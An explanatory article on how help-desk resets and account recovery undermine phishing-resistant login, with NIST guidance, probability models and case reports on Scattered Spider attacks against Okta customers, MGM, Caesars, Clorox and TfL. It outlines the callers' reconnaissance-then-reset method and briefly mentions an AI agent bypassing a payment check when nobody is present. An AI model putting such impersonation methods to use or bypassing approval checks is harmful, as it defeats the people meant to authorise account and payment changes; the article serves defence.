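# Help-desk resets and account recovery as a way around strong authentication

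## How people prove who they are, and what happens when they cannot

Account recovery is the process by which a person regains an account after losing the things that normally prove their identity at login. Almost every service with logins needs such a process, since people forget passwords and lose phones. But even if a company requires the strongest login available from every employee, an attacker can still take over an account with a phone call, because the person who answers can replace the login.

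The phone call is a case of social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving or persuading whoever can grant it. *Scattered Spider* (2023) is an advisory on a criminal group of that name, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. In July 2025 the agencies added a description of callers who posed as employees and persuaded IT support staff to reset the employee's password and move the employee's second login check to a device the callers controlled. The agencies urge every organisation to take three steps immediately, one of which is to adopt a kind of login that fake websites cannot defeat. That is sound advice, but on its own it does not protect against the phone call.

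### The parts of a login

An authenticator is something a user holds or knows that proves their identity at login, such as a password, a phone app or a small security key that plugs into a laptop. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), a standard published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-63B, sorts proof into three factors: something you know, something you have and something you are. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different factors. A cash machine, for example, requires a card that the customer has and a PIN that the customer knows. A password plus the name of a first pet is not MFA, because the user knows both.

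NIST allows fingerprints and faces to be used only alongside a physical authenticator, partly because they are not secrets (anyone can photograph a face). It also forbids automated voice comparison at login, which is somewhat relevant to telephone support, where a caller's voice is much of the evidence staff have.

When the second proof in ordinary MFA is a six-digit code that the user types in, a fake website can ask for the code and relay it to the real one. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents this by using a cryptographic key tied to the real site. When the user registers, the phone or security key creates a pair of keys for that one account, keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. At each login the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. The device will not sign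 a challenge from a look-alike address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Temoshok and colleagues' definition requires that the protection not rely on the user's vigilance, so it still works for a tired employee who clicks a bad link.

The consumer version of this technology is called a passkey. Users unlock it the way they unlock their phone, with a fingerprint or a PIN. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) report in *SoK*, a survey of how websites handle login and account recovery, that more than 400 million Google accounts had a passkey by May 2024.

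A successful login shows that someone controls the same authenticator as the person who logged in before, but not who that person is. Identity proofing establishes who somebody is from documents, biometrics or records. Most people have been through it when opening a bank account, where the clerk checks that the passport is genuine and that the customer's face matches the photograph. Binding links a new authenticator to an account. An employee's first day usually includes both, when someone in personnel looks at a passport and someone in IT registers the employee's phone. Nobody looks at the passport again after that, so every later login depends on IT having registered the right person's phone.

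NIST grades the strength of a login in three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3.

| Level | What the user must show | Phishing-resistant login | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Control of one authenticator | Optional | A password for a newspaper subscription |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it | A password and a code from a phone app, for webmail |
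| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware | Compulsory | A civil servant's smart card and its PIN |

Passkeys that sync between a user's devices through a cloud service cannot reach AAL3, because someone might intercept or share a key that leaves its device. The AAL grades apply to logins, and NIST has separate rules for users who cannot log in.

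### One lost phone

Hanna, an invented employee, handles supplier invoices at a manufacturing firm. Her work phone holds the key to her account. When she logs in on her laptop, the login page sends a challenge, she puts a finger on her phone, and the phone signs the challenge. No one at the firm has to judge whether she is Hanna. If a criminal sends her to a copy of the login page, her phone produces nothing that the criminal can use.

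Then Hanna leaves her phone in a taxi. Temoshok and colleagues tell organisations to treat a lost authenticator as stolen, so her employer has to assume that a thief has it. If she had a spare security key in her desk, she could log in with it and bind a replacement phone herself. NIST recommends that services encourage users to keep at least two means of logging in for this purpose. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standards, gave similar advice in 2019, though Blessing and colleagues judge that it was never realistic for the general public. Hanna has no spare, so she calls the help desk.

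The help-desk worker asks Hanna some questions and decides her answers are good enough. He removes the old phone from her account, resets her password and gives her a short-lived way to enrol another device. In a help-desk reset like this one, support staff or a support program replaces or removes a user's authenticators on request. Hanna binds a new phone and logs in with her fingerprint, and by lunchtime her account has the same assurance level as the day before.

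The strong login stopped protecting the account when the worker decided, from a voice and some answers, that the caller was Hanna. Losing the phone had not removed that protection, because whoever found it would still need her fingerprint or PIN. The cryptography also worked as designed when she enrolled the new phone, but everything after the call depends on the worker's judgment.

Account recovery is hard to secure because the user cannot log in as usual. NIST normally requires a user to log in before adding an authenticator, at the highest level the account supports or the highest level at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. This keeps an intruder with a stolen password from registering a security key. Anyone who could meet that requirement would not need recovery, so the service has to accept some other proof. NIST recognises recovery codes, trusted contacts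 and repeated identity proofing. It also allows a service to design its own method, such as a conversation with a support agent, provided that the service analyses and documents the risk.

Now suppose that Hanna still has her phone and the caller is somebody else. The worker hears the same story and asks the same questions. CISA and its partner agencies describe callers who have personal details from social media and leaked databases, so correct answers are weak evidence of identity. If the worker is persuaded, the stranger enrols a phone, and every login from that phone is a genuine phishing-resistant login at a high assurance level. An opinion piece in SC Media blames the procedure rather than careless staff, because "the process allows a human conversation to create cryptographic trust". That also fairly describes what happened in Hanna's case, where the worker did nothing wrong.

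A help-desk reset combines two decisions with very different risks. Disabling the old phone is urgent, and doing it by mistake only inconveniences an employee for an afternoon. Temoshok and colleagues accept a single factor for reporting a lost authenticator, and they note that failing to disable a compromised one usually does more harm than disabling one in error. Enrolling a new phone by mistake gives an impostor the account, while waiting mainly means lost work. Callers ask for both at once, so the urgency of the first request carries over to the second. The SC Media piece observes that a lost phone or a shift handover makes such requests urgent by design, which is why help desks tend to waive a manager's sign-off.

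A fallback route is any way to get the same access or effect without passing the normal check. Account recovery is one, and syncing passkeys creates another. When a phone maker copies a user's passkeys to the cloud, a new phone can fetch them, and Blessing and colleagues conclude that those passkeys are in practice only as secure as the cloud account. They consider it unavoidable that making an account easier for its user to recover also makes it easier for an attacker to get into.

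A hold period can soften the trade-off. It is a fixed wait between a recovery request and its effect, during which the service warns the real owner, who can object. In the impostor version of Hanna's story, a message to her own phone would have a good chance of exposing the fraud. NIST requires services to notify the user of every recovery, and Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may involve long waits. For an employee who cannot work without her account, even a one-day wait means a lost day of work.

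Attackers have also targeted binding without involving a help desk. In 2026 Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* documented callers who told users of Microsoft's business login service to register a new passkey. While each user followed what looked like Microsoft's procedure on a fake page, the caller registered his own passkey in the user's account. Okta, which sells login software itself, says the timing helped the attackers because Microsoft had begun to let administrators prompt their staff to enrol passkeys. Because the attackers gained access by enrolling a phishing-resistant authenticator, a firm that measures its security by how many staff have passkeys would have counted each compromised account as an improvement.

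### Fresh proof before a sensitive action

A login checks a person's identity only once. After Hanna logs in to her bank, her browser holds a secret that marks the session as hers, and the bank accepts each later click because of it, even if she has walked away and someone else is using the laptop. Step-up authentication addresses this by asking for fresh or stronger proof just before a sensitive operation. Hanna can look at her balance and send a friend a small sum without interruption, but when she tries to send several thousand euros to a new payee, the bank first asks for her passkey. *How to add passkey step up auth in your app*, a guide from Authsignal, which sells the feature, follows this pattern by letting small transfers through and requiring a passkey for large ones. It applies the same check to password changes, data exports and account deletions. NIST uses the term more narrowly,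 for raising a session from one assurance level to a higher one.

Step-up authentication depends on a person being there to respond, which may not be the case when an AI agent, a program that operates other software on a user's behalf, is doing the task. SecurityBrief UK gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a pair of headphones if the price is below $300. When the card payment triggers its usual security code, nobody is at the screen, and the agent either fails or bypasses the check. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that payment systems in general are designed for a human at the checkout and offer limited support for delegating authority to software.

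An application that acts for a user, such as an AI agent, typically holds an access token, a digital pass issued when the user logs in. Temoshok and colleagues warn that this token can remain valid long after the user has left, and they forbid services from treating it, without other signals, as evidence that the user is present. An agent could therefore use a single morning login to take hundreds of actions by evening, none of which the user has seen.

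An approval gate is a step-up check that an authorized person, the approver, must pass before a system carries out an action proposed by an AI agent. Suppose Hanna's firm has an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments, and Hanna is the approver for large ones. The agent proposes to pay a supplier €30,000. Rules separate from the agent class the payment as sensitive, so the system pauses it and sends Hanna a request showing the payee and the amount. She plugs in her security key, types its PIN and touches it. The key signs the system's challenge, and the system checks the signature against the key on record for her account before releasing the payment. If she declines or never answers, the system doesn't release the payment.

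Developers already build gates roughly like this. The practitioner embesozzi, in *Passkeys just in time authorization for AI agents*, describes one that checks each action against a policy and, if the action is sensitive, pauses the agent until the user approves with a passkey. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, holds the agent's request while a person approves it in a browser, where full authentication is possible. In April 2026 the security-key maker Yubico announced a design with IBM and the login company Auth0 that leaves routine tasks to the agent and sends high-risk ones to a person with a hardware key, according to Gliddon (2026) in *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security*. Yubico (2026) followed in July with firmware intended partly for such approvals. The firmware's support for a new web standard, which lets a key sign documents and transactions as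 well as login challenges, is still a developer preview. These are mostly sellers' accounts of their own products, so they are good evidence of how the gates work but not of how reliable they are.

The physical touch matters because software cannot supply it. NIST calls this property authentication intent. The user must respond explicitly to each request, and the authenticator itself has to establish that response, which makes it harder for malicious software on the laptop to use the key unnoticed. An agent running on that laptop faces the same obstacle. The signature shows that somebody with the key and its PIN responded to one request. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware backed authorization for AI agent workflows* goes further and treats the touch as proof that a human consciously authorised one specific action, but the signature does not show whether Hanna read the amount. Whether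 it was Hanna who responded depends on the binding between the key and her account, and she can lose a security key as easily as she lost the phone.

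## Why the easiest route sets the strength of an account

An attacker can try to get into Hanna's account through her login or through the help desk, and needs only one of them to work. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites a textbook rule, the Principle of Easiest Penetration, under which defenders must assume that an intruder will try every way in. Blessing and colleagues apply the same reasoning to accounts, and their survey covers login and recovery together because an attacker has no reason to distinguish them.

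### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose an account has n routes, and an attacker who tries route i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The account stays safe only if every attempt fails. If the routes are independent, meaning that the outcome on one does not change the odds on the others, the chance that every attempt fails is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). The attacker's chance of getting in is therefore:

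1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The same formula applies to repeated attempts on one route. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In an invented example, an attacker who tries Hanna's login 20 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success each time, has about a 0.2% chance of getting in. An attacker who calls the help desk 20 times, with a 1 in 50 chance each time, has about a 33% chance. Doing both raises the total only to 33.4%. Making the login ten times harder to break would lower that total to 33.3%, while halving the chance of success per call would lower it to about 18%.

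The conclusion holds even if the two routes affect each other. An attacker who tries both is at least as likely to succeed as with the better route alone, and the chance of success is at most the sum of the two routes' chances. Here that range is 33.2% to 33.4%, so the login hardly matters. Whether the calls are independent of each other matters much more.

Adding checks to a route helps only if the caller has to pass all of them. Suppose the help desk has three questions, and an impostor has an independent 1 in 50 chance of answering each correctly. If the worker requires three right answers, the impostor's chance per call is 1 in 125,000. If the worker moves on after each wrong answer and accepts any right one, the chance is nearly 6%, compared with 2% for a single question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure "OR-of-ANDs" because an attacker must defeat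 every check along a route but needs only one route.

In 2019 researchers at Princeton opened 50 prepaid accounts with five US mobile carriers, and their assistants called to have each number moved to a new SIM card. Websites often text login codes to a phone number, so whoever controls the number has a route into other accounts. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) reports that 39 of the 50 requests succeeded. In 30 of those cases the caller passed only one check and had failed every earlier one. In the other nine the caller passed none, so the carriers' software evidently let staff make the change without a check. The assistants gave scripted answers and used no other persuasion, so Lee and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound for real attackers. The carriers may have changed their procedures since, and the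 researchers tested too few contract accounts to say much about them.

Websites create the same weakness when they offer a less secure way to log in. Lee and colleagues found ten sites that recommended a secure login method but suggested an insecure one as a backup. According to *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022), a position paper on the standard behind passkeys, all the sites on a list of the 100 most popular that supported the standard in 2021 also let users choose another method. The paper cites an experiment in which 55% of participants fell for an attack that steered them to a weaker method.

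In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) score an account by its easiest route. They grade a password as low, a texted code as medium and a security key as high. When a user must present several of these together, the combination gets the highest grade among them, because an attacker has to defeat them all. When the user can choose between them, the lowest grade applies. An account protected by a password plus a security key therefore scores only medium if a texted code is enough to recover it. They applied the rule to the Google and Apple accounts of 185 survey participants. They left out recovery through Apple's customer service because their method could not easily represent it, so an account can score well even if a support agent can be talked into resetting it.

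Attackers also change their methods as defences change. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model a defender who chooses each round which threats to block and an attacker who then uses the cheapest one left, provided it is profitable. In their example, British banks replaced card signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began to use cloned British cards at foreign cash machines and stolen card details for remote purchases. A firm that gives all its staff passkeys should similarly expect more suspicious calls to its help desk. Calls also need very little development, whereas Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that the large initial cost of developing a technical attack leads criminals to put it off.

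Böhme and Moore conclude that a defender who is unsure which link is weakest can do better by protecting less at first and fixing the weaknesses that attacks reveal than by blocking everything at once. In their numerical example, each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn this way. That advice suits a reset that exposes one employee's mailbox much better than one that gives a stranger an administrator's account.

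### The cost of refusing the real owner

The firm could make its help-desk checks stricter, but that would also turn away some employees who really have lost their phones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the help desk receives 10,000 reset requests a year, ten of them fraudulent.

| Check | Honest callers who pass | Impostors who pass | Honest callers refused per year | Impostors let through per year, on average |
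|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 5% | About 100 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 90% | 1% | About 999 | 0.1 |

Under the strict check, the help desk refuses about 900 more honest employees a year and stops one more impostor every two and a half years, or roughly 2,250 refusals for each impostor. If a refusal costs the firm €100 in lost work, the strict check is worth having only if a successful impostor does more than about €225,000 of damage. An impostor could easily do that much at a company whose administrators use the same help desk as everyone else, but is very unlikely to do so by taking over a newspaper subscription.

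Even the accuracy assumed for the lenient check may be optimistic. According to Herley, mammograms detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. He uses these figures to explain how hard it is for criminals to pick out profitable victims, but the same problem arises in any search for something rare. A help desk as accurate as a mammogram would refuse about 650 honest callers a year and let through 0.6 impostors, which is worse than the lenient check on both counts.

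Because impostors are rare, experience also misleads the staff. Under the strict check, about 99 of every 100 callers whom the help desk refuses are telling the truth. A worker who bends the rules for someone who sounds upset will nearly always be helping a real colleague, and may go years without encountering an impostor.

Büttner and Gruschka score the risk of lockout separately, by counting how many things a user would have to lose before losing the account. In one example, a user can get in with either a phone alone or a memorised password and a tablet. The score is two, because losing any one of these still leaves a way in. Many of their survey participants would have lost access by losing a single device. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) describes takeover and lockout as opposite failures of the same design. Some combinations of connections between accounts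 have enabled takeovers, and the absence of others has locked owners out permanently.

### What a person can still prove

The obvious remedy is to make recovery as hard to defeat as the login. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) sets this standard and adds that recovery can be less convenient because people seldom use it. But Hanna's recovery cannot simply copy her login, which depends on the phone she has lost, so the help desk must ask whether an impostor could also produce each kind of proof she has left.

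The best substitute is proof that Hanna arranged in advance. A spare security key gives the same protection as the original because it works the same way, but users must register it separately with every service. Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues (2021) noted this drawback in *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication*, which compared twelve recovery methods. Some of the other methods relied on passwords, which passwordless login is meant to replace. Security questions are also arranged in advance, but they are weak proof. Kunke and colleagues cite a study in which 12% of the questions could be answered on the first attempt using social networks.

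Recovery codes, which are long random strings that the user stores somewhere safe, are hard to guess but easy to lose. Blessing and colleagues cite a survey of 281 users of Tutanota, an encrypted email service, in which only 14.8% had saved their code in more than one place. A few had not saved it because they were sure they would never need it. Some users will therefore contact the help desk without any proof of identity they set up beforehand, whatever the service recommends.

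Fresh identity proofing does not depend on anything Hanna set up for logging in. She can show her passport again, and the firm can compare it with its records. This works well for an employer, which knows who its employees are, but badly for a website that never knew its users' names. It is also harder to do remotely. Blessing and colleagues warn that fraudsters can increasingly fake voices and live video, so a video call is weaker evidence than an office visit.

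Hanna's manager could also vouch for her, and some consumer services let users name trusted contacts for this purpose. But anyone close enough to vouch for a user probably knows enough to impersonate them, and contacts can be deceived. Facebook withdrew a feature of this kind after scammers had exploited it, though it never gave a reason. Requiring two contacts out of three makes a single dishonest or gullible friend less dangerous, but the user then has to reach a second person.

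A hold period can expose an impostor only if the real Hanna notices the warning. Suppose she overlooks one warning in five, another invented figure. The impostor's chance per call then falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 250, and the chance that at least one of 20 calls succeeds falls from about 33% to about 8%. Blessing and colleagues note that users often fail to notice or respond to warnings about logins. A warning is also useless if it goes to the stolen phone, or if the owner has died.

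A service can avoid all these judgments by refusing to recover accounts at all. Some services that encrypt data end to end have no choice, because only the user holds the key. The provider cannot restore it, and a caller cannot get it from a support agent. But a user who loses every device, the password and the recovery code loses the data permanently. Apple gave this risk as its reason for making end-to-end encrypted backups optional. An employer can reduce the loss by giving Hanna a new account and copying her files into it. But if the new account has the same access as the old one, creating it is itself a fallback route, and the firm still has to check who is asking.

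### How failed calls change the odds

The 33% figure assumes that the 20 calls are independent, which they may not be. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a preprint on how automation affects attack and defence, observes that identical attacks on one target typically all fail or all succeed. Whether this applies to a help desk depends on where the 1 in 50 comes from. If one help-desk worker in 50 is lenient, each call has a separate chance of reaching one, and 20 calls give the attacker about a one-third chance. If the help desk always asks the same question and the attacker knows the answer for one employee in 50, repeating the call leaves the chance at 2%. The attacker can raise it back to 33% by impersonating 20 different employees, if any of their accounts will do.

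A failed call can also make the next one more likely to succeed, because the caller learns what the help desk asks. In some of Lee and colleagues' test calls, staff disclosed account details before the caller had passed any check. Scores like Büttner and Gruschka's describe an account at one moment, so they cannot show this effect. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* extends the method to track how access changes as users and attackers add or remove credentials.

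Calls leave traces, so a firm can stop an attack before it succeeds. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of success, and after each failed call there is a 5% chance that someone notices and blocks all further attempts. An attacker who keeps calling until he succeeds or is blocked then succeeds only about 29% of the time. If half of all failed calls raise the alarm, the figure is about 4%. (With success probability p and detection probability d, it is p / (p + (1 − p)d).) Lohn's formula gives about 8% in the first case, which is too low because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, when some succeed sooner.

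This objection holds only if the firm acts on failed checks. If a worker refuses a caller and just takes the next call, the attacker can try another worker. Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers respond to a failed check by delaying the request for 24 hours and notifying the customer, or by refusing further requests for a time.

The economic objection is that calls are slow and most accounts are not worth the trouble. Herley notes that even if there were two million cybercriminals, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people never face a determined attacker. He counts labour-intensive social engineering among the attacks that do not scale, because deceiving twice as many people takes about twice as much work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) concludes that someone who attacks in bulk does not face a weakest-link problem. Knowing a dog's name might open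 the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

This explains well why most people with weak recovery settings come to no harm, but it is much less reassuring for companies. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim need high value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. A large firm's system administrators fit that description, and their job titles are often public, so the weakest route into their accounts is the right thing to worry about.

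### What automated support changes

A support program that can reset accounts, like the assistant that handled resets for Instagram, removes much of the protection that comes from each attempt being slow. The attacker no longer has to spend a quarter of an hour on the phone for each attempt and can hold many conversations at once, so the attack begins to scale, in Herley's terms. The program can therefore be a greater risk than a person even if it is much harder to fool. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 50 against a human worker, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

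The attempts may not be independent, since a program with fixed rules should give the same answer to the same request every time. That protects accounts as long as the rules are sound. If they contain a mistake, the same request will work against every account with the same settings, whereas a lenient worker is a danger only during his own shift. Lohn worries that AI will let attackers vary their attempts easily, so that each of a thousand tries is different. A support program that responds differently each time would have a similar effect.

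Automation can also make attacks easier to stop. A program can check every request against all earlier ones, including those a human worker would never hear about, and can enforce a hold period that a worker might waive out of sympathy for the caller. Limits on attempts have to cover more than one account at a time, because an attacker who tries once on each of 1,000 accounts never reaches a per-account limit. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, that attacker has a 63% chance of taking over at least one account.

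Limits on attempts matter less if each request must pass more than one check. Lohn's main result is that a small increase in the number of independent defences can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. With a second compulsory check of the same strength, the attacker's chance per attempt falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. The checks must be separate, because if the program that assesses the caller's story can also waive the second check, an attacker can pass both by deceiving it once.

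## Case reports of break-ins that began with a help-desk reset

At the end of August 2023, Okta warned its customers that criminals were phoning their IT service desks. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes callers who tried to persuade support staff to reset every MFA factor on the accounts of highly privileged users. The callers targeted Super Administrators, who control the login system for a whole company. According to TechTarget's later news story *Okta*, the company counted four victims between 29 July and 19 August.

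Okta believed that the callers either already had the administrators' passwords or could interfere with the system that checks passwords. MFA was the only thing still keeping the callers out until a service-desk worker removed it.

One successful call could give the intruders access to the whole company. From a Super Administrator's account, they reset other administrators' authenticators, raised the privileges of chosen accounts and sometimes removed the requirement for a second factor. They also misused a feature, designed for mergers, that lets people who log in to one company's system use another company's applications. By connecting a login system of their own, they could enter applications as other employees. An attacker in this position can do everything the help desk can, so he no longer needs it. If Hanna's firm used such a system, her account would be only as safe as the recovery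 process for its administrators' accounts.

Okta urged customers to use phishing-resistant methods for enrolment and recovery as well as for login, and to have help desks check callers visually. It also suggested that a line manager approve each reset, according to Waldman, a TechTarget reporter. Okta described the caller's voice as North American, confident and clear, so workers could not rely on someone sounding out of place. On 9 September, Okta also advised limiting help-desk accounts so that they cannot change the accounts of the most privileged users. This protects administrators even when a caller fools the worker. Someone must still be able to recover an administrator's account, but that can be a few people who know the administrators personally.

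### Caesars and MGM

Okta later told TechTarget that Caesars Entertainment, a casino operator, was one of the four victims, and that its competitor MGM Resorts was a fifth, attacked after 19 August. Okta did not identify the other three.

Caesars reported the attack to the US securities regulator on 14 September, describing social engineering aimed at an outside company that provided its IT support. By 7 September the intruders had copied Caesars' loyalty programme database, which held members' Social Security and driver's licence numbers. If Okta's dates are right, they had begun at least 19 days before that. The Wall Street Journal reported a ransom payment of $15 million, which TechTarget repeats without presenting it as fact. S&P Global (2023) notes that Caesars' casinos and betting apps kept running throughout.

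The call to MGM is probably the best-known help-desk attack, but there is little public evidence for its details. According to CBS News' *Criminal exploits of Scattered Spider earn respect of Russian ransomware hackers*, the hackers picked an employee and researched him online, then one of them called the help desk in his name and had his password reset. CBS names no source for this, and MGM declined its interview request. MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, has described the attack as "partially social engineering", according to Vixio, a gambling-industry news service. Okta's statement is better evidence because it includes MGM in a series of attacks that worked through service desks. A help-desk call is therefore likely, but nobody at MGM or Okta has confirmed whom the caller impersonated or what the help-desk worker asked him.

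ALPHV, a criminal group that supplied other criminals with ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment), published its own account of the attack on 14 September. *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023) reproduced the statement in full. ALPHV did not explain how it had got into MGM's network, but claimed to have been there since Friday 8 September, with Super Administrator rights in Okta and the equivalent rights in Microsoft's cloud. The group said that when MGM noticed, the company shut down the servers that connected its network to Okta, and on Sunday blocked access to Okta entirely. ALPHV claimed that it then encrypted more than 100 of the machines that host MGM's servers on 11 September.

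MGM disclosed a "cybersecurity issue" on the same day. Slot machines stopped and hotel door keys failed. Hornbuckle told an industry conference in October that the company had been "completely in the dark" for four or five days, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’* (2023) puts the disruption at nine days. Hornbuckle said MGM had shut down many systems itself to protect data and the criminals then "shut the balance of it down for us", according to The Nevada Independent's *Hornbuckle* (2023). ALPHV also said MGM had begun the shutdown before any ransomware ran.

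Hornbuckle said that the intruders never reached the company's core systems, while ALPHV claimed to have gained the highest privileges available. Neither is a neutral witness, since Hornbuckle was reassuring customers and investors and ALPHV was still hoping to be paid.

The claim that the break-in took a ten-minute phone call has the weakest support. It comes from a post by vx-underground, an online archive of malicious software, which attributed it to ALPHV. News outlets repeated it, including Engadget in *Hackers claim it only took a 10-minute phone call to shut down*. ALPHV then denied having spoken to anyone about the attack before its statement of 14 September. Dissent found no confirmation of the original claim and concluded that it was possibly refuted. ALPHV may have lied in its denial, but that would also make its claim about the ten minutes less credible.

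The loss is much better documented. In a filing with the regulator, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the attack had cost its Las Vegas and regional properties about $100 million in September. Press reports often describe this as lost revenue, but it is a loss of operating earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent. MGM also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers, and it expected its insurance to cover the financial impact. According to S&P Global, $100 million is about 10% of the same earnings a year earlier. MGM's full results later showed that those earnings had fallen by 16% to $714 million in Las Vegas alone, according to CoStar, a property-data company. That drop of roughly $136 million may not all be due to the attack, so MGM's estimate is plausible.

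The intruders also took personal data about customers who had dealt with MGM before March 2019, including names, contact details, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. They obtained Social Security or passport numbers for a smaller number of people. MGM did not believe they had obtained passwords, bank account numbers or payment card details.

CBS reports that MGM refused the hackers' demand for $30 million. That refusal cannot explain the start of the outage, because MGM had begun switching systems off before any ransomware ran. Caesars's payment may therefore not be why it avoided the disruption that MGM suffered. Most of MGM's $100 million loss came from closing hotel and casino systems. A company that had detected the intruders sooner, or could have isolated part of its network, might have lost far less from the same call.

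### How the callers prepare

The July 2025 update of the joint advisory, which CISA and its partner agencies based on FBI investigations up to June of that year, contains the fullest official description of the method. The agencies report that the criminals spread an attack over several calls. They first find out what steps a help desk requires for a password reset, then phone employees and help desks to collect the details those steps require for a chosen employee. They ask the help desk for the reset only after that.

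In the campaign that the agencies describe, many of the callers only ask what a reset involves. The previous section's arithmetic doesn't cover these calls, because it treated every call as an attempt that either succeeds or fails. Honest employees may ask the same question, so a worker who explains the procedure has refused no request and has no reason to raise an alarm. A firm that counts failed identity checks would therefore miss these early calls.

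Such preparation defeats a check only if knowing the procedure helps someone pass it. A caller who learns that the help desk asks for an employee number can find the number beforehand, but learning that it requires an office visit with a passport doesn't help him pass.

The agencies also warn that the intruders often search a victim's email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed them, and often join the calls where the company plans its response. A warning about a suspicious reset is therefore useless if it goes to a mailbox the intruder has taken over or to a stolen phone.

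The agencies list about three pages of defensive measures, including phishing-resistant MFA, controls on remote-access software, offline backups, closer monitoring for risky logins, and continued staff training against fraudulent calls and messages. None of the measures specifies what a help-desk worker should check before resetting an account, even though the advisory is about criminals who call help desks. The agencies do tell organisations to test their defences against the listed techniques, which include persuading a help desk over the phone. They also refer readers to advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published after attacks on British retailers. That advice included a review of how help desks verify staff before resetting passwords.

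### When a contractor runs the desk

As in the Caesars case, the call in the Clorox case went to an outside supplier. Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, sued the IT contractor Cognizant in a California court in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's service-desk agents reset passwords and MFA for a caller without the checks Clorox had specified. The caller then allegedly obtained the same resets for the account of an employee in IT security. Clorox put its damages at about $380 million.

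Clorox's complaint against Cognizant is unusual because it includes what Clorox says are transcripts of the calls. According to Clorox, the agents did not ask for proof of identity. If that is accurate, the case is evidence about whether workers followed the procedure, not whether the procedure would have stopped the caller. Cognizant rejected the blame, replying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services and had failed to protect its own systems. Clorox is seeking $380 million and chose which calls to quote, so the transcripts need the same caution as other evidence from one side.

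A contractor's help-desk agent also has less information for checking a caller's identity than a colleague would. A colleague in Hanna's building might recognise her voice or know that she is on holiday this week, but an agent who serves several companies can usually only follow the procedure each company has given him.

In April 2025 attackers broke into two British retailers, Marks and Spencer and the Co-op. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had got in through a sophisticated impersonation and that a third party was involved. The company expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other mitigation. The Co-op lost personal data on 6.5 million members and estimated lost sales of £206 million. Press reports said employees' passwords were reset at both companies. Neither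 company published a detailed account of the calls, and CISA and its partners cite only press speculation about who was responsible.

### Prosecutions since 2024

Criminal cases offer better evidence, since prosecutors can obtain phone records and seize servers. Defendants can also challenge the allegations, although few of these cases have reached a verdict.

The attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, began with social engineering of its help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. Trains and buses kept running, but the attack severely disrupted services such as customers' payment accounts. TfL then had to reset the passwords of all 28,000 employees, according to The Independent's *Pair admit major TfL cyberattack that affected 28,000 employees* (2026). It had to do this without being deceived about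 someone's identity again.

Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the day their trial was due to start, and on 16 July a London court sentenced each to five and a half years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service puts the cost to TfL at £29 million (*Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*). The Independent reported £39 million, probably by confusing pounds with dollars, since SecurityWeek (2026) converts £29 million to $39 million.

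US prosecutors have separately charged Jubair over an attack on the federal courts. He allegedly contacted the courts' help desk on 8 January 2025 and tricked a worker into resetting another person's password, Fortune (2025) reports. From there he allegedly took over two more accounts, one of them a federal magistrate judge's. Prosecutors say that he and others searched the judge's email for the word "subpoena", the name of their group and the name of another alleged hacker facing charges. Whether a firm can tolerate a reset that exposes one employee's mailbox and learn from it, as the previous section suggested, depends a great deal on whose mailbox it is.

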